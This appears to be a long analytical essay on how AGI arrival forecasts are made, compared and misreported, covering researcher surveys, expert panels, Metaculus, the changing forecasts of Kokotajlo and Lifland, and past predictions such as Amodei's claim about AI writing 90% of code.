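Even when an official takes a date from someone else, it is good evidence of whom the official trusts. The 2025 disclosure suggested that the Commission took its view of AI's pace from the people building it, and von der Leyen said much the same openly the following year. In her speech of 16 September 2026, she argued that if the people developing the technology are thinking it is time to slow down, "then we should be too" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*).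 In its own summary, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the Commission promises to bring the main AI laboratories together to discuss how Europe can help them "pace the frontier", a phrase Amodei had introduced four days before the speech.

This time nobody had to file a request to learn where her view came from, and it was easy to check whether the executives agreed. Altman and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call, but Stanciuc notes that Mark Zuckerberg had publicly taken the opposite position the day before she spoke.

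## Surveys and forecasting panels as a comparison

Von der Leyen took her date from people who had volunteered their predictions. Surveyors instead choose a group and ask everyone in it the same question, including people who would never bring up AGI themselves. Respondents usually have to give a probability for each date, and those who think AGI will never arrive can say so and be included in the results.

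### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, the project that recoded the MIRI predictions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the two run in summer 2022 and October 2023. The first went to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences, and got 738 replies. The second added four more venues and got 2,778. About one in six of those contacted took part each time.

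The surveys asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption and to ignore tasks, such as jury service, in which being human is an inherent advantage. This milestone is stricter than most definitions of AGI.

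Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reached 50% moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060, in the previous six years. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The extra venues don't explain the change, because the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

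Each respondent in the survey gave three dates with probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047, though perhaps few respondents would give that year as their own estimate. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so another analyst could get a different year from the same answers.

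The method does include people who answer "never", whom a collection of quotations leaves out. In 2023, Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. If one respondent in ten had ruled the milestone out, the averaged curve could never rise above 90%, and it would reach 50% only once the other respondents averaged about 56%.

The same curve gives a 10% chance by 2027, which is about when Anthropic said it expected powerful AI. So even in 2023, researchers as a group thought the dates that company leaders were naming were unlikely but hadn't ruled them out.

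### All tasks or all jobs

Grace and colleagues asked another random group of respondents when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 2023 answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer about every task. In 2022, the answers were 2164 for full automation of labor and 2060 for every task.

This gap is odd because jobs are made of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. Respondents were assigned their question at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain a gap this size.

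Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would account for some of the delay. But the question about jobs told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", as the question about tasks did. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. They note that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues undisrupted. The people asked about jobs had also just estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have led them to think of the hardest cases.

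The two sets of answers also conflict about the near future. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts from a careers advice organisation, says the researchers gave AI a 25% chance of being able to do all tasks by the early 2030s. Those tasks presumably include AI research, yet the median researcher asked about the job of AI researcher gave it only a 5% chance of being automatable by 2033.

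The form of the question made a large difference. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimated the chance within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. For all tasks, the first group's 50% date was 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's was 2057, 34 years away. That gap is larger than the change in the combined date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release. The shift between surveys still looks real, since even 2057 is earlier than the combined date from 2022.

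Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that many survey respondents made up an opinion on the spot. He compares them to the people in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". A researcher who has spent years on robot arms may never have thought about when machines will be able to do everything. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the timing, only 7.6% answered "a great deal".

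The wording of interviewers' questions presumably affects company leaders' answers in the same way. A chief executive asked "will we have AGI by 2030?" may imply a later date than one asked "when will we have AGI?", but nobody randomly assigns the two wordings to measure the difference.

### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, who answer alongside 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) and about 1,400 members of the American public.

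The panel dated AGI in its eighth round, in April and May 2026. The next two rounds were about risks and benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale to customers that does two things:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.
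- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The institute's heading gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast, but the forecast dates apply only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40% rather than 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median date is around 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of two answers as one person's belief.

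The question is also partly about opinion. Someone could think AGI will exist in 2035 but that most panellists will deny it until 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute had already misreported answers to a question of this type. In an early round, it asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events, then reported the answers as if experts had given a probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that these are different quantities. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

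Because the panel surveys the same people repeatedly, it can track changes in their views. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The researchers' 13-year shift is harder to interpret, because most of the 2023 respondents hadn't answered in 2022.

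### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. On 26 July 2026, its forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,900 people had contributed.

The Metaculus forecast for general AI has moved a lot. In 2020 it was about fifty years away. According to 80,000 Hours, by February 2026 the date with a 50% chance of arrival was 2033, two years later than the forecast a year before. Over the next five months, that date moved more than two years earlier. The forecast for a "weakly general" system is even less stable. It was June 2028 on 20 June and September 2027 by 26 July. These forecasts change so quickly that any citation of them needs to include the day.

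Neither question matches what company leaders usually mean by AGI. The weaker system has to pass a college entrance exam and play video games, and the stronger one has to answer expert questions and assemble a Lego set. Both have to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. 80,000 Hours argues that the stronger test is too hard, because robotics is lagging, and also too easy, because a system could pass it without being able to do most remote jobs.

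Platform forecasts can be too early. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast of January 2026 for the weakly general system, but the question was still open in July 2026.

### The public and the politicians

Opinion polls ask about worry or jobs more often than about dates. In a 2023 Gallup poll that Grace and colleagues cite, 75% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. That expectation is compatible with any AGI date.

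The expert panel's eighth round allows a better comparison. All participants estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median estimate was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public.

The public's answer is hard to reconcile with its other answers. When the round began, the longest tasks AI could do at that success rate took an hour and a half. The public's median for the end of 2026 was three hours, or one doubling in eight months. Getting from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half more doublings, yet the public expected this to take about ten years. These are group medians, so the same people did not necessarily give both answers, but respondents don't appear to have been extending a trend. Before the round closed, METR had already measured a model at three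 hours and six minutes.

No published survey seems to have asked legislators, officials or their staff when they expect AGI. The expert panel includes policy specialists, but advising on policy is different from holding office, so their answers can't stand in for the views of the 151 members of Congress with no substantial quotation on AI. An anonymous questionnaire for congressional staff, with three dates and a box for "never", would be cheap to run.

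### Do people name earlier dates in public?

AI Impacts tried to measure this by setting survey medians beside the medians of similar people in the MIRI collection. It made seven comparisons. In four of them AI Impacts could calculate a difference:

| Survey | Similar people's public statements | Survey median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years later |
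| Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | 2 years earlier |
| AGI-09, a conference on AGI | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years later |
| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years later |

In the other three, the survey respondents came from a mix of groups, and their median fell within the range expected from the statements. AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates "on the order of a decade" later than statements do.

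The four differences average just under ten years, but that summary is generous because more than half of the total comes from Bainbridge. If the other three comparisons count as zero, the average drops below six years. Both sets of data also include Kruel's interviews. But the method may understate the gap, because the year recorded for a public statement can be later than the speaker's own median date.

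AI Impacts had expected a gap, because a survey also reaches people who have no exciting view or strong agenda to advertise. The gap can arise even if everyone is honest. If a hundred researchers sincerely give dates between 2030 and 2100, but the ten with the earliest dates give all the interviews, the public will think researchers expect AGI sooner than they do as a group.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of the computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy on its expert panel. The panel as a whole expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading laboratories. Working in industry therefore doesn't seem to lead people to predict very early dates by itself, though the industry panellists may not work at the companies closest to AGI.

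### Who is being compared

This table compares the main groups. The estimate for company leaders comes from 80,000 Hours, which summarized their view as expecting AGI in two to five years.

| Group | When | What they were dating | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | January 2025 | AGI, by each speaker's own definition | 2027–2030, mostly without a probability |
| AI researchers | Summer 2022 | Machines better at every task | 2060 |
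| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | 2116 |
| Panel experts | Spring 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | A general AI system, including robotics | November 2030 |
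| Panel experts | Spring 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks | 2028 |
| Public | Spring 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks | 2037 |

The three rows on eight-hour tasks can be compared directly, as can the panel experts' and superforecasters' dates for AGI. The 2022 and 2023 answers about every task show a change over time. The other figures in the table are not properly comparable. The gap of about 22 years between the leaders' dates, around 2028, and the experts' 2050 can't all be called hype, because it also includes differences in definition, in wording and in the evidence available when each group spoke.

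The groups in the table were also selected in different ways. Company leaders are included because of their jobs, which attract optimists. Metaculus forecasters chose the question themselves, and 80,000 Hours thinks they are unusually interested in AI. The panel's public group consists largely of keen participants from earlier studies, though the institute weights their answers to match the population.

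The researchers are the least self-selected of the expert groups, since their invitation emails described the subject only vaguely. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare samples of people who did and didn't respond. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who responded as among those who didn't, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Most such characteristics had no significant link with the dates respondents gave, but researchers with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others.

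Panels of skilled forecasters can also have selection bias. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of exceptionally successful forecasters, gave about a 28% chance by 2030, using what 80,000 Hours treats as the same definition. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts may explain part of the difference, but Samotsvety's members had also spent far more time on AI, and people who do that are more likely to have already thought it important.

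### What the researchers got wrong

The researchers' short-range forecasts are easier to check. In an earlier survey, in 2016, Grace asked 352 researchers to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Alexander went through the list in 2023, using his own judgement about what AI had achieved, and found that the researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They had predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year.

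The 2022 survey asked about the same milestones again, and the forecasts were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than expected and none later. Three of the nine had been met before the survey began. For example, AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but respondents put that milestone in 2027. They may have suspected a trick question, but that wouldn't explain their forecasts for another five milestones, which they put between four and ten years away and which ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed.

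Alexander's explanation is that respondents were partly choosing a number of years from the present rather than a calendar date. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if they had only been doing that. In his account, they tended to place anything that sounded moderately hard five to ten years away, regardless of when they were asked, which happened to be about right in 2016 but no longer was by 2022.

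The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers answered a newer version of the survey, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though he himself had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The expert panel did better in 2025, when it gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help solve one, by 2040.

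The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most over the following period. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

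A run of misses in one direction suggests that the elicited AGI dates are more likely to be too late than too early, but it doesn't show by how much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the year's results about equally well, and the slight lead of the group with later dates could easily be chance. Two people can expect the same test scores next year and still disagree by decades about AGI, because only one of them thinks the tests measure most of what matters.

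## Following individual forecasters over time

Most surveys reach different people each time, so they can't show whether any one person changed their mind. A few forecasters have made enough public estimates for readers to follow their views over years. Two of the longest records belong to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, and his colleague Eli Lifland.

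Their team, the AI Futures Project, published both histories in January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The post was a reply to newspaper articles, so they had a reason to make themselves look consistent, but many of the entries quote public statements that anyone can check. They define AGI as AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work.

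### Kokotajlo: from 2070 to 2027 and back out to 2030

| When | Median for AGI | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Reconstructed from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Reconstructed from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A 50% chance of passing "the point of no return" by then |
| August 2021 | 2029 | His later recollection |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | His later recollection |
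| December 2022 | 2027 | The project's account of his view after he joined OpenAI |
| November 2023 | 2027 | When AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs |
| February 2024 | 2027 | His statement about AGI |
| January 2025 | 2027 | His statement about AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | His statement about AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | His median for an "intelligence explosion" |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | His statement about AGI |
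| November 2025 | Around 2030 | His statement about "our timelines" |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Published forecast |

The first two dates are guesses. In 2018 Kokotajlo told the forecasting site Metaculus that there was a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which the post says "maybe means something like 2070 median". If AI had the same chance of arriving in every year, 30% by 2040 would imply a median of about 2061, and the 40% he gave in early 2020 would imply 2047.

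The biggest apparent recent jump, from 2050 to 2030 within a single year, is also poorly documented. The November 2020 figure is for when people can no longer change how things turn out, which may not be when AGI arrives. OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in mid-2020, but the post gives no reason for the change.

The evidence for December 2022 is also indirect. In the quotation for that month, he says only that his timelines had "shortened somewhat". The better source is a post from February 2025, in which he said his median had been 2027 since 2022.

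Even so, the record helps with a question about company employees, which is whether their dates were already early before they were hired. Kokotajlo's median was 2029 when he joined OpenAI and fell to 2027 while he worked there. He left in 2024 and still said 2027 the following January. So the job may have moved his date by about two years, but he already expected AGI soon. (The post is inconsistent about when he joined, giving early 2022 in his own words and late 2022 in the project's.)

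The number of years he expected to wait for AGI also changed. Between December 2022 and January 2025 his date stayed at 2027, so the wait shrank from about four and a half years to two and a half. Over the next twelve months, he moved the date more than three years later.

He gave reasons for most of that slip. In February 2025 he credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimate when AI will master a hard set of tests and then add time for the skills those tests leave out. But he said the real cause was probably events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

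In August 2025 he endorsed Ryan Greenblatt's view of the year so far. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024. But Greenblatt had thought a much larger jump was possible, and it hadn't come. A forecaster's date can therefore move later even in a year when AI improves faster than before.

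### Lifland: from 2060 to 2031 and back out to 2035

| When | Median for AGI | Reason he gives |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Roughly shared the published estimate of Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had badly underestimated progress on two sets of test questions |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten, but probably fast progress such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgotten, but partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
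| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the project's model, and high scores on a test of AI research engineering |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model's early dates for a "superhuman coder" |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Published forecast |

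Lifland admits that he has forgotten why he moved a forecast by twelve years. Few people would admit this, and his candour makes the rest of the record easier to trust. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to go into AI safety. By 2024 he was spending much of his time with people in the field, and his own date moved towards theirs.

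Lifland's argument also helped persuade Kokotajlo to move his forecast from 2027 to 2028. Because the two influenced each other, their forecasts shouldn't count as two independent opinions. Someone who collected only one quotation from each would have no way to know this.

Lifland's forecasts have also differed from those of his own model. In April 2025, two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman coder. His own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be badly wrong, and he put AGI a year after that. In January 2026, his forecast for full automation of coding was about a year and a half later than the new model's, but his forecast for AGI was about a year and a half earlier.

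Small movements in either series may not reflect a change in the forecast. The project plots a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so Lifland's "2035" in November became 2035.5 on the graph and his later "January 2035" became 2035.0. The apparent six-month shift may only mean that he was more precise the second time.

### Four forecasts in 2026

In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2029 and mid-2033 respectively. A reader asked in the comments whether the July 2029 date in one of the charts implied a 50% chance that AI could design a competition-winning robot by then, and was told that it did.

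The update focused on an earlier milestone, the automated coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

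The main reason for the April change was faster progress in coding. Both men had thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now estimated four months, and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an automated coder would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years. He cut the task length to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

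The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo thought AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to programmers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings, which at five months each is about 21 months and gives May 2028.

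His own median was six months earlier. The full model lets AI speed up its own development, and he also considered how closely events had followed *AI 2027*. Putting his numbers into the simple formula therefore doesn't give his forecast.

Lifland's August forecast was much more spread out than Kokotajlo's. He gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, before Kokotajlo's median, and a 90% chance by October 2070. Kokotajlo's 90% date was April 2030. Their medians were about two years apart and their 90% dates about forty, so a series of medians doesn't show most of this disagreement.

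At about the same time, Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo gave his median for full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. So in the summer of 2026, a reporter could have correctly quoted his forecast as 2027 for the automated coder, 2028 for automated research or 2029 for AGI.

In the August update, the AI Futures Project also said that its dates would now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, although some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. This change in assumptions may explain part of the shift between April and August.

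The largest update came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4%.

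All the authors now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They meant a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also now gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If the upper end of that range is Kokotajlo's, his median is back in 2027, where it was from 2022 until January 2025.

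Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's evidence is only about AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but expect progress to stall afterwards for lack of data from other fields, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds about the stall. This is a good objection to the AGI figure but a much weaker one to the prediction about AI researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gave even that prediction a probability somewhat below 50%, though he thought the update went in the right direction.

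### How two and a half years became seven

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model of AI progress, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model did. The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and other newspapers ran similar stories.

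The AI Futures Project identified three mistakes in this coverage. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had been confident a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027. *AI 2027* tells a detailed story set in that year, but they wrote in its first footnote that the story showed "something like our mode" and that their median dates were later. Kokotajlo and Lifland reported that those medians ranged from 2028 to 2035.

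In the darker of the AI 2027 scenario's two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, as Lifland confirmed in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Inc's headline, which said Kokotajlo predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027, is therefore wrong even as a summary of the scenario.

The AI 2027 authors are partly to blame for this. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, but changing the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. Scott Alexander, a co-author, hedged in the subtitle of his launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which reads "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The authors left the explanation in a footnote until November 2025, when they moved it to the foreword.

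The second mistake was to compare different statistics. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with a date from the new model. The Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. The project conceded that this was an easy mistake to make, since it hadn't featured its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

The date from the new model wasn't quite a median either. It came from running the model once with every input set to its median, which can give a different answer from running it many times with varied inputs and taking the median result. Suppose AGI requires two stages in a row, each with a median length of two years and the same chance of ending in any given month until it ends. Adding the medians gives four years, but the median for the whole wait is about 4.8 years, because a stage can run far more than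 two years over its median but can't finish more than two years under it.

The same four papers also misattributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo. The site then used Lifland's settings by default, as noted in the page's introductory text. The project has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved later by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

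### How far apart a mode and a median can be

A made-up example shows how much the second mistake can matter by itself. Suppose that in April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, a forecaster's wait for AGI followed a log-normal curve, the lopsided shape that Legg used. Its median is 3.5 years. Its spread, σ (sigma), is 0.8, which means there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the wait lasts between 1.6 and 7.8 years. For any log-normal curve,

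mode = median × e^(−σ²)

Here the mode is 3.5 × e^(−0.64), or about 1.8 years, which puts it in early 2027, while the median falls in late 2028. A reporter who compared this forecaster's old mode with her new median would announce a delay of about 20 months even if the forecast hadn't changed.

The gap between the mode and the median depends heavily on how uncertain she is. With σ at 0.4, the mode would be 3.0 years away, six months before the median. With σ at 1.2, it would be ten months away, more than two and a half years before the median.

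On the original curve, 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, at 19%, but there is a 62% chance that it arrives after 2027. She could reasonably set a story in 2027 while expecting AGI to come later.

A forecaster's median also moves back automatically as months pass without AGI, because those months are ruled out. On this curve, reaching January 2026 without AGI would push the median back by little more than a month. Kokotajlo's median moved back much further than that, so he had also changed his mind.

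### Still in circulation in October

In *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (12 October 2026), Voss wrote that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI "from 2027 to 2034" in January 2026. Neither year was Kokotajlo's median at the time Voss implies. The year 2027 is the modal year from the scenario. The 2034 date seems to be for superintelligence, which Voss also puts at around 2034, and probably came from the model run with Lifland's settings.

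By then the project's correction had been public for more than eight months, and two further updates had moved the dates earlier. According to the headline, he was pushing AGI back, but at the time he expected an automated coder in November 2027. Four weeks later his team said that automated AI research would probably arrive in 2027 too.

After the November update, people who follow the subject closely made the opposite mistake. Tadepalli wrote "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027", although the forecasts gave a 35–65% chance before 2028, and any figure below 50% means it probably won't arrive by then. In the notes to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the host gives Kokotajlo's probability of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 as above 50%. A few paragraphs later, the host writes that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence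 next year", which is a stronger claim with a deadline a year earlier.

### Rules for compiling a series

Anyone building a record like this can avoid most of these problems by following a few rules:

- Plot modes, medians and 10% dates as separate lines. If a source gives only a mode, leave the median blank.
- Start a new line when the milestone changes. In 2026 the project's headline forecasts moved from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, and joining the two would create a shift that nobody made.
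- Mark reconstructed points, and keep the original answer beside them so that others can redo the conversion. Mark recollections too, with the date when the person wrote them down.
- Keep a model's output apart from its author's opinion, and record whose settings produced it.
- Record what the forecast assumes and when that changed. Kokotajlo's dates since August 2026 are for a world without a deliberate slowdown, so if governments or companies do slow AI down, a late arrival won't show that he was wrong.
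- Copy the date as precisely as the speaker gave it, and don't treat a move of less than a year as real if either date was a bare year.
- Note the reason for each move and who suggested it.
- Look for a newer estimate before calling one current. Kokotajlo's January figure was out of date by 2 April.

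## Claims whose dates have passed

Following a forecaster over the years shows how their predicted dates moved, but not whether they were right. So far, hardly any claims about AGI itself have passed their dates. Most claims whose dates have passed are about smaller milestones, such as how much code AI would write.

### Eleven predictions for 2025

The LessWrong writer jessicata collects AI predictions every year. She calls her 2025 list a convenience sample, meaning she didn't search systematically. She preferred specific, near-term predictions because she could judge them sooner. The list has about 85 entries, of which only 11 were due by the end of 2025.

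| Who | What they predicted for 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| jessicata herself | AI would still fail an easy variant of a word puzzle she had set | False |
| teortaxesTex | By the third quarter, a model as good as OpenAI's o3 would fit in 256 GB of memory | False, but close |
| Jack Gallagher | Developers would mostly stop using Adam, a standard training algorithm | Partially correct |
| Elon Musk | AI would be smarter than any single human | Mostly false |
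| Aidan McLau | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem | False |
| Victor Taelin | AGI, meaning a program that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does | False |
| Gary Marcus | No system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks | Correct |
| Dario Amodei | AI would write 90% of the code | False in the relevant sense |
| kimmonismus | The AI agent Manus would replace half of white-collar jobs | False |
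| Miles Brundage | AI would be able to cause a very serious incident | Likely false |
| chatgpt21 | AI would score 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam | False (the best score was about 37%) |

Nine of the 11 claims were more or less false, and all but one of those nine, jessicata's own, had expected too much of AI. She warns that people who make striking short-range predictions are more likely to expect AI to be impressive.

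A verdict of "false" also doesn't show how close a prediction came. According to jessicata, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model about as good as o3 one quarter after teortaxesTex's deadline. A Millennium Prize problem was apparently solved in September 2026, nine months after McLau's deadline. Both predictions count as false, as does the claim about white-collar jobs, which was nowhere near true.

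Readers argued more about the claims' deadlines and meanings than about what had happened. Testingthewaters pointed out that their own prediction ran until February 2026, and it is now listed under that year. Another reader asked why a claim by the research group Forethought, about a century of progress in a decade, was dated 2035, since the decade starts only once AI is transformative. jessicata replaced the entry. A third reader thought that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, one of the tasks in Marcus's set. That would still mean AI could do at most two of the tasks, and Marcus would have been wrong only if it could do five.

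The dates of some of the list's predictions for 2026 have also passed. Julian Schrittwieser expected models to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by the middle of the year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the model completes tasks of that length only half the time. At 80% reliability, METR's best measurement that spring was about three hours, so Schrittwieser was right only if a 50% success rate counts as being able to do the work.

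### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Asked about jobs on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months we "may be" in a world where AI writes "essentially all of the code" (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

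The deadlines were therefore June to September 2025 for the 90% and March 2026 for the rest. He gave no probability for either, although minutes earlier he had given a probability of "maybe 70 or 80 percent" for a bigger claim, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years. He also didn't say whose code he meant.

The forecast was bold for its time. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) describes a program trained to tell human from AI-written Python, which its developers ran on 31 million functions from the code-sharing site GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI was generating just over 30% of the functions in the United States. Anthropic puts its own share before February 2025 in the low single digits. The two figures are so far apart that they probably measure different things. The 30% figure comes from classifying finished code, whereas Anthropic counts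 what its records can attribute to Claude, and those records have gaps.

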